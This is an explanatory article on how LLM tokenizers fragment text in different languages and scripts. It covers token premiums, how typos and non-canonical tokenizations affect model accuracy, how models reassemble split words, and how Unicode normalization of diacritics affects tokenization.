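If the vocabulary has no token for a character, the tokenizer represents it with tokens that each cover one or more of its bytes. Petrov and colleagues give the example of "မ်ႂး", a Shan word for "you", which has four characters (Unicode code points) and 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens. Three of the characters begin with the bytes 225 and 128, which share a single token (number 25870), so each of these characters takes two tokens, one for that pair and one for its last byte. The remaining character begins with a different pair and takes three tokens, one per byte.

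Token 25870 represents the first two bytes of 64 different code points, so the model needs the next byte to identify the character. It receives a separate vector for each of these two pieces and has to learn to combine them. When it writes Shan, it must also produce the pieces in the right order, or the result is not valid text.

Common scripts are affected too. GPT-4's tokenizer needs three tokens each for more than 65% of kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese, and two for some Cyrillic letters. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, measures the share of characters that a tokenizer splits across tokens. This share helped predict how well models could guess text in each language, but the correlation could have other causes, such as the amount of training text.

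Other languages use about one token per character. Arimbur and colleagues found this for Devanagari with the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5. This is probably because even a small amount of Hindi text repeats the same few dozen letters and vowel signs, so BPE soon learns the merges that build each one from its bytes. Any particular pair of letters is rarer, and a whole word is rarer still, so BPE adds English words first and may never add these to the vocabulary. Hindi and English sentences are about equally long in characters, but Hindi needs 4.8 times as many tokens, so an English token holds nearly five characters on average.

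The way a tokenizer divides text before applying merges can have the same effect. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that many common tokenizers first split Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala text into units smaller than what readers see as a letter. The tokenizers' rules for separating words from punctuation and other symbols can wrongly treat a vowel sign as a symbol. BPE cannot merge across such a split, so a tokenizer that divides "नमस्ते" at its vowel sign could never make the word a single token, however much Hindi was in its training text.

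Arimbur and colleagues also tested about 60,000 separate Hindi words, which average 6.4 characters. GPT-4's tokenizer used 7.96 tokens per word and Qwen2.5's used 7.16, both more than if each character were its own token. GPT-4o's tokenizer used 3.37, and the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, a newer model from the same Indian developer, used 2.78.

### Long words with many endings

Fragmentation also affects languages in plain Latin letters. English often uses separate short words where other languages add endings. "In my house" is "talossani" in Finnish, where "talo" means "house" and the endings mean "in" and "my". The three English words are so common that each is likely to have its own token. A Finnish noun has many forms, each much rarer than those English words, so the tokenizer usually splits them into pieces.

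*The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) measured the average fertility of six tokenizers on translations of the same texts:

| Languages | Tokens per word |
|---|---|
| English and Romance (such as Spanish) | 1.2–1.7 |
| Germanic | 1.7–1.9 |
| Slavic | 2.2–2.5 |
| Uralic (such as Finnish) and Baltic | 2.7–3.0 |

These figures exaggerate the disadvantage, because a long word with several endings expresses what English needs several words to say. Arnett and colleagues mention an extreme case from Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, in which one word means "They wanted to catch a walrus". That word could take six tokens and still use no more than the English sentence.

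Premiums avoid this problem because they compare whole texts. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the premium was 1.87 for Estonian, 1.99 for Finnish and 2.21 for Lithuanian, compared with 1.55 for Spanish and 1.64 for Italian. These differences are far smaller than the differences in fertility. They are also small compared with the differences between tokenizers, across which the fertility of Ukrainian ranges from 2.16 to 3.62.

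### Script or the amount of data?

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on translations of the same sentences in 111 languages. Odia needed about ten times as many tokens as English, despite having a similar number of characters, and Hindi needed over four times as many. Languages with less data generally needed more tokens, but script was a stronger predictor than the amount of data available. Hindi counts as a high-resource language, yet it needed far more tokens than many Latin-script languages with much less data.

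Developer support for a language did not guarantee a low token premium. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese, but its tokenizer fragments them far more than Māori and Amharic, which Qwen3 does not support.

Shared letters explain much of the difference in token counts. More than 500 languages use the Latin script, and even one with hardly any training text of its own can reuse merges that BPE learned from English, Spanish or Indonesian. Odia shares its script with few other languages, so BPE has to learn nearly all the useful merges from text in Odia script.

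The amount of data may still matter despite this comparison. The resource categories describe how much material exists for a language, which may differ greatly from how much of it the developers put into the tokenizer's training text. Hindi text, for example, could be plentiful overall but scarce in that training text.

Ahia and colleagues tested the role of data more directly by giving every language the same amount. They trained tokenizers on translations of the same text, using one language per script and vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 entries. Token counts still differed between languages, even with the largest vocabularies. Small vocabularies had little effect on the counts for Latin script and Hangul, the Korean alphabet, but greatly increased them for most other scripts.

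Arnett and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language, so English could not crowd out the others. Token counts still differed widely between languages when each had 300 megabytes of text and the tokenizers had the same vocabulary size. To check whether the quality or subject of the text caused the differences, they retrained tokenizers for seven of the worst-affected languages on translated text, which lowered the token counts by only about 1%. Three of the seven, Cebuano, Luxembourgish and Maltese, use Latin letters.

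Spaces are one cause of the differences in token counts between languages. BPE normally doesn't merge across a space, so a language that spreads a sentence over many short words needs at least one token for each word. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, the differences between languages shrank, but bytes per character and the length of the text still had an effect.

Unequal training data is therefore not the only cause of token premiums, but it is probably the main cause of the most extreme ones. Odia's premium is 12.48 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.43 with Sarvam-30B's, although the letters and words are the same.

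### Yoruba and Bengali

A small audit shows how much a tokenizer's vocabulary can change the ranking of languages by token count. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) wrote 120 short texts like those a programming tutor might give Python beginners, and compared translations into five languages.

| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
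| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Although Yoruba was the only one of the five languages in Latin script, it had the highest premium with GPT-4o, up from the lowest with Mistral. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a lower premium than Mistral's for all five languages, but Yoruba ranks highest because its premium fell the least. It fell by less than a third, while the Bengali premium fell by almost two thirds.

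The Bengali texts were the same for all three tokenizers, so the difference between 1.56 and about 4.5 comes entirely from the tokenizers. The Bengali script does not by itself explain the high premiums, because GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes it at a much lower premium.

The audit's Yoruba texts were machine translations that the researchers checked only for obvious errors. All the translations kept Python terms such as "TypeError" in English, which lowers the token premiums. The premium for the longer Bengali texts averaged 1.50 overall, but 1.79 for those written almost entirely in Bengali script.

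Câmara's count, which used a published translation of the declaration, also put Yoruba above Tamil and Bengali with GPT-4o. But its figure of 3.14 for Yoruba may be too high. The same count gives Vietnamese a premium of 4.45 with GPT-4's tokenizer, compared with 2.45 on FLORES-200, possibly because the files store some accents as separate characters. That would inflate the count for Yoruba too.

Comparing Yoruba with African languages that use Latin letters and few or no marks gives an estimate of how much of its premium comes from its marks. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the premium on FLORES-200 was 1.95 for Swahili, 2.00 for Hausa and 2.20 for Zulu, against 2.96 for Yoruba. So a Latin-script language that the vocabulary covers poorly seems to need about twice as many tokens as English even without marks, and the marks may account for most of the rest of Yoruba's premium. This estimate is rough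 because the languages also differ in other ways.

Accents don't necessarily add many tokens. French has many accents, yet its premium with the same tokenizer was 1.60, close to the 1.55 of Spanish. French accented sequences are common enough in web text for BPE to learn them, while "ẹ̀" and "ọ́" are rare outside Yoruba and a few other languages. When the vocabulary has no piece containing the marked letter, the tokenizer splits the word there, and the plain letters on either side can't share a token.

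### What newer tokenizers have changed

The 2023 figures are out of date for many languages, but not all. The next table shows premiums on FLORES-200. The GPT-2 column comes from Petrov and colleagues, and the rest come from Arimbur and colleagues.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7.46 | 4.78 | 4.43 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 9.65 | 5.90 | 5.04 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
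| Tamil | 15.58 | 7.63 | 6.11 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 13.38 | 12.48 | 9.73 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.86 | 12.76 | 8.93 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 2.09 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

GPT-4o's tokenizer lowered the token premiums (token counts relative to English) of Hindi, Bengali and Tamil to the level that many European languages had under GPT-4's tokenizer. Odia's premium also fell, but the language still needs five times as many tokens as English, and Santali's premium rose slightly. Santali text has 2.79 times as many bytes as English, so a premium of 13.72 means that an English token holds about 4.9 times as many bytes as a Santali one. English tokens hold only about five bytes, so Santali must use close to one token per byte, with almost no merges. Câmara found that the premium for Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, fell from 9.99 to 6.76.

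Mizo, an Indian language written in Latin script, needed about 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English with every tokenizer. Its script therefore helped it avoid the highest ratios but did not eliminate the gap with English.

With some tokenizers, a token of Thai or Chinese text now covers well over one character on average. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per Thai character, or almost three characters per token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, uses 0.67 tokens per Chinese character.

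A newer model does not always have a newer tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues found that OpenAI's software assigns GPT-5 the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same vocabulary and merges as DeepSeek-V3, apart from some special tokens. DeepSeek's premiums therefore remain at 2.81 for Hindi and 5.58 for Odia. Arimbur and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini, because neither has a public tokenizer.

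## What a changed character does inside the tokenizer and the model

A typo changes which tokens the model receives, and sometimes how many, and the model has to recover the intended word from them. Researchers have studied this process mostly in English. Some have also changed how text is split into tokens without changing any letters, which separates the effect of segmentation from the effect of wrong letters.

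### How a typo changes the tokens

The toy tokenizer from the first section shows how a typo blocks a merge. Its merges, in order, are e+s, es+t, l+o and lo+w, and they turn "lowest" into "low" and "est". In the typo "lowset", no "e" comes directly before an "s", so the first merge cannot apply. The second merge needs the "es" from the first, so it cannot apply either. The other two still apply, and the result is four tokens instead of two: "low", "s", "e" and "t".

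*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an English example. The word "young" is a single token, but a stray "e" turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The model then looks up the vectors for those two tokens instead of the one for "young".

Even capitals and spaces can change how a word is tokenized. In examples from *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022), "signature" is one token after a space but splits into "sign" and "ature" without one, and "SIGNATURE" splits into "SIGN" and "ATURE".

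A typo can also make a model fail without splitting a word into several tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Each word has its own token, yet the change made 6 of the 14 models fail.

Their Turkish examples show how differently tokenizers handle the same mistake. "Saatteki" means "in the hour", from "saat" (hour), and writers often misspell the ending with a "d". "Ineğin" means "of the cow", and the misspelling keeps the "k" of "inek" (cow) where Turkish spelling requires "ğ".

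| Tokenizer | saatteki (correct) | saatdeki (error) | ineğin (correct) | inekin (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | sa·atte·ki | saat·de·ki | ine·ğ·in | ine·kin |
| GPT-4o | s·aat·te·ki | s·aat·de·ki | ine·ğ·in | ine·kin |
| Qwen3 | sa·atte·ki | sa·at·de·ki | ine·ğ·in | ine·kin |
| Llama 3.2 | sa·atte·ki | sa·at·deki | ine·byte·byte·in | ine·kin |
| XGLM | saat·teki | saat·deki | in·e·ğ·in | in·ekin |
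| mBERT | saat·tek·i | saat·deki | unknown | in·ekin |

Neither error reliably adds tokens. Of the ten tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues list, seven split "saatdeki" into as many tokens as the correct word, and nine split "inekin" into fewer. The exception for "inekin" is mBERT, which replaces the correct word with its "unknown" token but can encode the misspelling. With Gemma 2's tokenizer, the error in "saatdeki" produces a token for "saat" that the correct spelling lacks.

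These splits do not predict accuracy well either. On Turkish grammatical errors like these, the model with GPT-4o's tokenizer lost 5% of its accuracy, the one with XGLM's lost 23%, and the one with Gemma 2's lost 29%. Of the three tokenizers, only Gemma 2's moved the boundary, but the model with XGLM's lost nearly as much accuracy, so the results do not clearly show that moving a boundary is worse than changing one token. The percentages cover many different words, so these two examples can explain only a little of them.

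In some scripts, a typo hardly moves any token boundaries because most tokens are single characters. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) gives the example of "nepālī" (Nepali), which has six characters in Devanagari, three of them vowel signs. A tokenizer that splits words at vowel signs cuts it into six single-character pieces. Replacing one character leaves the other five pieces unchanged, whereas the typo in "youneg" left nothing of the original token. Heavy fragmentation therefore makes the tokens more stable under typos, although the model has more pieces to combine.

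### How the model rebuilds the word

The vectors for the tokens pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama2-7B, an older open model that much of this research uses, has 32. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position, so a vector that started as "neg" can come to represent a whole word. Researchers call this process detokenization, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to a 2022 study.

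Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested how well Llama2-7B does this. They took English words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which token in the vocabulary was closest to the running vector of the last piece. By layer 15, the closest token was the one for the whole word in more than 80% of cases. When they added a typo to each word instead, the figure was about 40%.

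Splitting correctly spelled words into unfamiliar tokens did much less damage than real typos. This suggests that the wrong letters account for much of the harm from typos, and that new token boundaries, the popular explanation of the robustness gap, are probably not the main problem. The comparison is not exact, since typos may also produce stranger tokens than random splits do.

Words that normally take several tokens have no single token to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector of the word's last token into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. The model succeeded with a vector from at least one layer for 77.4% of the words. Multi-token words are far more common in languages that tokenizers split heavily, but this test was in English.

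A further experiment showed that the model uses the rebuilt word to answer questions. Llama2-7B named the capitals of 95% of countries when each country's name was a single token, and 88% when the researchers split the name in two. When they then deleted the feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name, in about 5% of the layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random lowered it to 74%.

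Where a tokenizer splits a word can matter more than how many pieces it produces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compared two ways of splitting "advanced". After "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B predicted suitable next words, such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", a split that looks natural to an English reader, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

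To find out which parts of the model do the work, they paired a split that succeeds with one that fails. They copied the result of one component from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how much closer the failed run came to the successful word:

- "Po" + "or" succeeds and "err" + "or" fails. The last piece is the same, so the difference must come from the first. Copying the attention result from the second layer closed 53% of the difference.
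- "Fo" + "lder" succeeds and "fo" + "od" fails. The first piece is the same, and copying attention closed only 1%. Copying the feed-forward result closed 53%.

Attention therefore carries information about the preceding piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested. In Llama2-7B, a third piece added about three layers to the process, but each further piece added less than one. Going from two tokens to three thus seems to require more processing than going from five to six. All the words were English and had their own token, so the result may not hold for words that are always split into several tokens.

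In the most extreme case, every character is a separate token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models English questions in this form and measured what share of the usual tokens they could find in the running vectors:

recovery = usual tokens found ÷ usual tokens in the text

On easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B recovered up to 96.8% of the tokens and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8% but lost 2.3 points, so the recovery score predicts robustness poorly across model families. Within a family, larger models recovered more in the early layers and were more robust, and the smallest Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) lost 24.5 points.

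Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the recovered words from the vectors, starting in an early layer, or stopped the characters of a word from exchanging information through attention. Doing the same only in later layers had little effect, which suggests that the models had already used the words by then.

Tsuji and colleagues looked for individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks, that respond to typos. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). To separate typos from changes in segmentation, they compared three versions of each definition: the correct text, a version with typos ("you" + "neg") and a correctly spelled version cut into the same number of tokens ("y" + "oung"). Each neuron's score was

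typo score = activity with typos − the higher of its activities on the other two versions

Switching off the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores lowered the smallest Gemma 2 model's accuracy on text with typos from 86% to 73%. Accuracy on correct text fell more, from 100% to 84%, so the model seems to handle typos largely with the same neurons it needs for ordinary text.

### How far the damage spreads

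*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed several kinds of perturbation in English Wikipedia text through small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. It compared what a model wrote after a perturbed passage with what it wrote after the clean one, scoring the difference from 0 (identical) to 1. For the smallest GPT-2, replacing 5% of characters with those on neighbouring keys gave a difference of 0.51, while replacing 5% of tokens with random ones gave 0.18.

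However, the two rates are not equivalent, because the typos affected several times as many words as the token replacements. If each character has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of containing an error.

Inside GPT-2, typos and random character changes also made the layers' vectors less similar to those for clean text than any other perturbation did. But the comparison matches vectors by position. If a typo splits one token into two, every later token shifts by one position, and the calculation compares vectors for different words. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Because of it, their figures cannot separate the effect of the shift from real damage to the model's representations.

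### Changing the tokens but not the text

A cleaner test keeps the text identical and gives the model a different sequence of tokens that spells it. For a text x, the possible sequences form the set

T(x) = { t : decode(t) = x }

where t is a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary and decode(t) is the text it spells. The tokenizer normally produces just one of these sequences, the canonical tokenization. All the others are non-canonical tokenizations. If a model's output f depended only on the text, any two sequences t₁ and t₂ from the set would give roughly the same result:

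f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂)

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 English benchmarks with the canonical tokens split at random into smaller ones. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. With every character as a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Only the Qwen results fit the claim that changes in English tokenization barely affect models, though later work often cites the study as evidence for it.

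The study also found that models confuse non-canonical tokens with spelling mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B could correctly repeat more than 90% of words given to it in non-canonical tokens. But when it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split into non-canonical tokens, it did little better than chance. Versions of the models without instruction tuning often continued text in non-canonical tokens with spelling mistakes, such as "I aam glade tio hear", while instruction-tuned versions answered normally.

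Ghosh and Jyothi extended the test to 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026). They used six sets of questions: school maths, finding answers in a text, reading comprehension, school science, exam questions and choosing the right ending for a passage. They changed the tokens of the whole question, including the answer options.

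A text usually has far too many tokenizations to list. With Gemma 3's tokenizer, a typical Tamil sentence has about 10⁷². To sample them fairly, Ghosh and Jyothi treat each position in the text as a point and each possible token as an arrow from the point where it starts to the point where it ends. Every path from the beginning of the text to the end is a tokenization.

Suppose a vocabulary contains "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat". The word "cat" has three tokenizations: cat, c·at and c·a·t. One of these begins with "cat" and two begin with "c", so the method chooses "cat" with a probability of 1/3 and "c" with a probability of 2/3. After "c", it chooses "at" or "a" with equal probability, so each tokenization has a 1/3 chance overall. A longer text can be split in many more ways into short tokens than into long ones, so a random sample usually has many more tokens than the canonical tokenization.

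The table shows the average scores and relative drops. The random figures are averages of five samples.

| | Canonical score | Drop with random tokens | Drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The text was the same throughout, so these losses come entirely from how it was split into tokens. Gemma was the most robust to random tokens and Qwen to single characters, while Llama lost about twice as much as either. Larger models lost somewhat less. On the task of finding answers in a text, scores with random tokens fell by 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and by 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

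Both studies tested the same Llama model, which allows a rough comparison of English with the multilingual average. Its overall drop with random tokens was 12.3% in English and 23.8% in the multilingual study. Part of that difference comes from the choice of tests, as a comparison of similar ones shows:

| Llama-3.1-8B, random tokens | English drop | Multilingual drop |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.3% | 27.5% |
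| Exam questions | 17.0% | 20.4% |
| Science questions (harder set) | 18.5% | 24.3% |
| Passage endings | 20.7% | 25.8% |

The multilingual drop is larger on all four, but it is nearly twice as large only in maths. The comparison is rough because the questions were not identical, the multilingual averages can include English, and the two studies sampled tokenizations differently. Zheng and colleagues only split existing tokens, while Ghosh and Jyothi also allowed new tokens that cross the old boundaries.

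### New boundaries or more tokens?

Random tokenizations are usually longer, so the losses could come from the extra tokens rather than the new boundaries. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with non-canonical tokenizations that had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical ones. The next table shows some results for tokenizations 0% to 5% longer. The paper does not name the model, but the canonical scores are close to Qwen's.

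| | Canonical | Similar length | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 | 1.5 | 1.8% |
| Russian | 82.9 | 81.1 | 1.8 | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 82.0 | 78.0 | 4.0 | 4.9% |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 62.5 | 4.4 | 6.6% |
| Basque | 45.6 | 41.1 | 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 | 5.3 | 6.8% |
| Nepali | 57.6 | 50.8 | 6.8 | 11.8% |
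| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 | 7.8 | 9.9% |

New token boundaries can reduce accuracy even when the token count hardly changes. This is also a robustness gap, since English lost almost nothing while Hindi, Arabic and Hungarian lost several points. The gap does not follow script, since Hungarian, which uses Latin letters, had the largest absolute loss, and Chinese lost only slightly more than English.

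Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the performance gap "largely persists" in this test, but the results seem to support a weaker conclusion. The average loss across the 24 languages was 2.8 points, while Qwen lost about 6.5 points on the science questions with ordinary random tokens. If the unnamed model is Qwen, more than half of the loss disappeared. This does not show that length caused the part that disappeared, because a tokenization of nearly the same length probably also keeps more of the original tokens.

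They also tested tokenizations up to 5% shorter than the canonical ones, but only for some languages. Scores often fell further with these, by 9.5 points in Croatian and 7.7 in Ukrainian, though they rose by 3.7 in Serbian. Shorter tokenizations are rare, so these scores may come from a small and unusual selection of questions.

### Does fragmentation explain the losses?

Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more tokens per word are more sensitive to non-canonical tokenization. The similar-length results broadly fit this, since Hungarian, Basque, Arabic and Hindi words tend to take more tokens than English ones. But models were also trained on much less text in most of these languages than in English, which could produce the same pattern.

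To examine individual questions, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the odds of a correct answer:

log(odds) = a + b × C + c × F

Here C is 1 if the model answered the question correctly with canonical tokens and 0 otherwise, and F is the question's number of canonical tokens per word. A negative c means that the model was more likely to get a question wrong under non-canonical tokenization if the question's words were split into more canonical tokens.

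The value of c was −1.11 in English, −0.97 in Chinese, −0.15 in Italian and −0.14 in Basque. One more token per word would reduce the odds of a correct answer to about a third of their original value in English (e^−1.11 = 0.33), but only to 87% in Basque. Few English questions differ by that much, though. A more realistic difference of 0.2 tokens per word would reduce the odds to 80%.

This supports a link between fragmentation and sensitivity, but it is weak evidence about the gap between languages. Each regression compares questions within one language, and questions with rare, fragmented words may simply be harder. C only partly corrects for this, since a model can get a hard question right by a narrow margin or by guessing. If fragmentation had the same effect in every language, the Basque and English values should also be similar.

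Ghosh and Jyothi left Bengali, Gujarati, Armenian, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu out of their main analysis because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters, leaving few other ways to split them. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid tokenizations with Qwen's tokenizer, compared with about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's, and many Armenian sentences have only one with Qwen's. The main analysis therefore lacks the languages that would be most useful for studying fragmentation.

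Separate results on the science questions are available for seven of the nine languages. With random tokens, Qwen's average relative drop in these languages was about 9%, close to its 8.5% in the main group. Gemma's was about 14%, compared with 9.9% in the main group. The Gemma result fits the fragmentation explanation better, but guessing affects both results. Random answers would score about 25%, and Qwen's canonical score in Tamil was only 36.1%, so it could fall only about 11 points before reaching chance.

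The test compares a model's score on canonical tokens with its score on other tokens. If a language's canonical tokens are already tiny, any harm from fragmentation lowers both scores, so the drop between them can be small even when fragmentation is harmful. A low score on canonical tokens doesn't prove that fragmentation is harmful, because it could also come from too little training text.

Another experiment suggests that sensitivity to changed tokens isn't simply linked to fragmentation. Ghosh and Jyothi used the models' internal vectors to match sentences with their translations, and compared the results under different tokenizations. European languages with plenty of training text gave the best matches but also lost the most when the tokens changed. Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally held up well, especially with single-character tokens, probably because many of their characters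 are already separate tokens. Thai was the most sensitive. Languages with high scores can drop further, but the results suggest that a model can also be sensitive because it relies on large, familiar tokens.

More tokens can even improve accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B single-character tokens, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% on counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% on identifying what a piece of code does.

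Together, the experiments show that token boundaries affect accuracy, often more in other languages than in English, but they do not show that fragmentation is the reason. Ghosh and Jyothi say that vocabulary, training data and other factors may all play a part, and that separating them would require experiments that change one factor at a time.

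## Vowel marks, tone marks and the encoding of accented characters

In languages with diacritics, the same word can reach a tokenizer in more than one form. Writers can often leave the marks out. Unicode can also store many marked letters in more than one way, so two words that look identical on screen may become different tokens. English uses almost no diacritics and rarely has either problem.

### Required and optional marks

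According to the Unicode Consortium's *Characters and Combining Marks*, an acute accent makes a distinct letter in some languages and shows stress or tone in others. Whether writers may omit the accent also depends on the language. In French, it is part of the spelling and distinguishes "marche" (walks) from "marché" (market). Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, give the example of Greek "νόμος" (law) and "νομός" (county), which differ only in the position of the accent.

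In Yoruba, the underdots in "ẹ" and "ọ" mark different vowels from plain "e" and "o". An acute accent above the letter marks a high tone and a grave accent a low one. Wiktionary's *About Yoruba* treats the underdots as part of the spelling and includes them in page titles, but shows tones only in the line below the title. Yet tone alone distinguishes "ọkọ" (husband), "ọkọ́" (hoe) and "ọkọ̀" (vehicle). Olatubosun (2023), in *Yoruba and Unicode*, counts Yoruba and Igbo among the African languages that depend on marks to distinguish words.

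Arabic text normally omits the marks for short vowels. The letters كاتب can spell kātib, "writer", or kātaba, "he corresponded", and the reader uses the sentence to tell which is meant. Other optional marks show a doubled consonant or a grammatical ending. The dots that turn س (s) into ش (sh) are required, and Unicode encodes the letter and its dots as one character.

How many marks an Arabic text has depends on its readers. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a collection of Arabic texts, 82.6% of words in children's books had at least one mark, compared with 53.8% in poetry, 5.6% in novels and 1.3% in news. Religious texts also use many marks. Since models learn mostly from ordinary web pages, they have probably seen far fewer marked words than unmarked ones.

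### Two ways to store one letter

The letter "é" can be encoded as one code point (U+00E9) or as a plain "e" followed by the accent U+0301. The two look the same, but a program that simply compares code points treats them as different. The Hindi letter "ढ़", which has a dot underneath, also has two encodings. Gorman and Pinter found the word for "flood" stored both with and without a separate dot character in one professionally made collection of Hindi sentences.

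The choice affects how a tokenizer splits the word. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) compares the patterns that several tokenizers use to divide text into words before they apply any merges. The patterns of GPT-2 and GPT-4 look for unbroken runs of letters, and Unicode classes a separate accent as a mark, not a letter. The accent therefore breaks the run. GPT-4's pattern also allows a word to begin with one character that is not a letter or digit, so it attaches the accent to the letters that follow. For the French word "été" (summer), the patterns give these pieces:

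| How the accents are stored | GPT-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the letters | été | été |
| Separately | e, accent, te, accent | e, accent + te, accent |

BPE cannot merge across these divisions, so the second version of "été" can never become a single token.

This is seldom a problem in French, because most text online already stores accented letters as single code points. One exception is file names on Apple's computers, where the file manager still separates accents from letters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*.

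### The four normalization forms

Unicode normalization removes such differences by converting equivalent encodings of a character into one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines the process:

1. Split every combined character into its parts, and keep splitting until nothing more comes apart.
2. Put the marks after each letter into a fixed order.
3. Join letters and marks again wherever Unicode has an approved combined character.

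There are four standard forms. NFD (D for "decomposition") stops after the second step, and NFC (C for "composition") completes all three. NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps as NFD and NFC, respectively, but also replace characters that differ from ordinary ones mainly in appearance, such as a superscript digit or the joined letters "ﬁ".

| Original | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
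| é | e + acute | é | e + acute | é |
| ẹ́ | e + underdot + acute | ẹ + acute | e + underdot + acute | ẹ + acute |
| ﬁ (one character) | ﬁ | ﬁ | f + i | f + i |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 | 25 |
| ł (Polish) | ł | ł | ł | ł |

The K forms are risky for general text because they can change values, as in the fourth row, where two to the fifth power, which is 32, becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text. None of the four forms splits the "ł" in the last row, because Unicode does not treat its stroke as a separate mark.

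The second step matters when a letter has several marks. One Yoruba writer may type "ẹ" and then the accent, while another types "é" and then the underdot. Both see "ẹ́" on screen, and NFC converts both to "ẹ" plus an accent. Arabic has the same problem when a consonant has both a doubling mark and a vowel mark. Gorman and Pinter found the Arabic word for "number" with the vowel mark first in one collection and the doubling mark first in another. Unicode's fixed order puts the vowel mark first, which need not match how linguists analyse the script as long as every program uses the same order.

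Yoruba remains at a disadvantage even after NFC normalization, because letters such as "ẹ́" and "ọ́" keep a separate tone mark. GPT-2's pattern splits "dọ́gba" ("equal") into "dọ", the tone mark and "gba", while GPT-4's splits it into "dọ" and the tone mark joined to "gba". French "été" stays whole after the same normalization. These splits may be one reason for Yoruba's high premium with GPT-4's tokenizer.

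Language Log's *Agbègbè ìpàkíyèsí* calls the Unicode Consortium's policy hypocritical because it provided combined letters for "sufficiently powerful constituencies" and told everyone else to wait for better software. The Consortium responds to requests for new combined letters by saying that they would only add more ways to encode the same text. It has also frozen the normalization form NFC, so normalization would split any new combined letter back into a base letter and its marks. Olatubosun finds that Unicode is only part of the problem for Yoruba, since marks are also lost or misplaced when people move text between programs.

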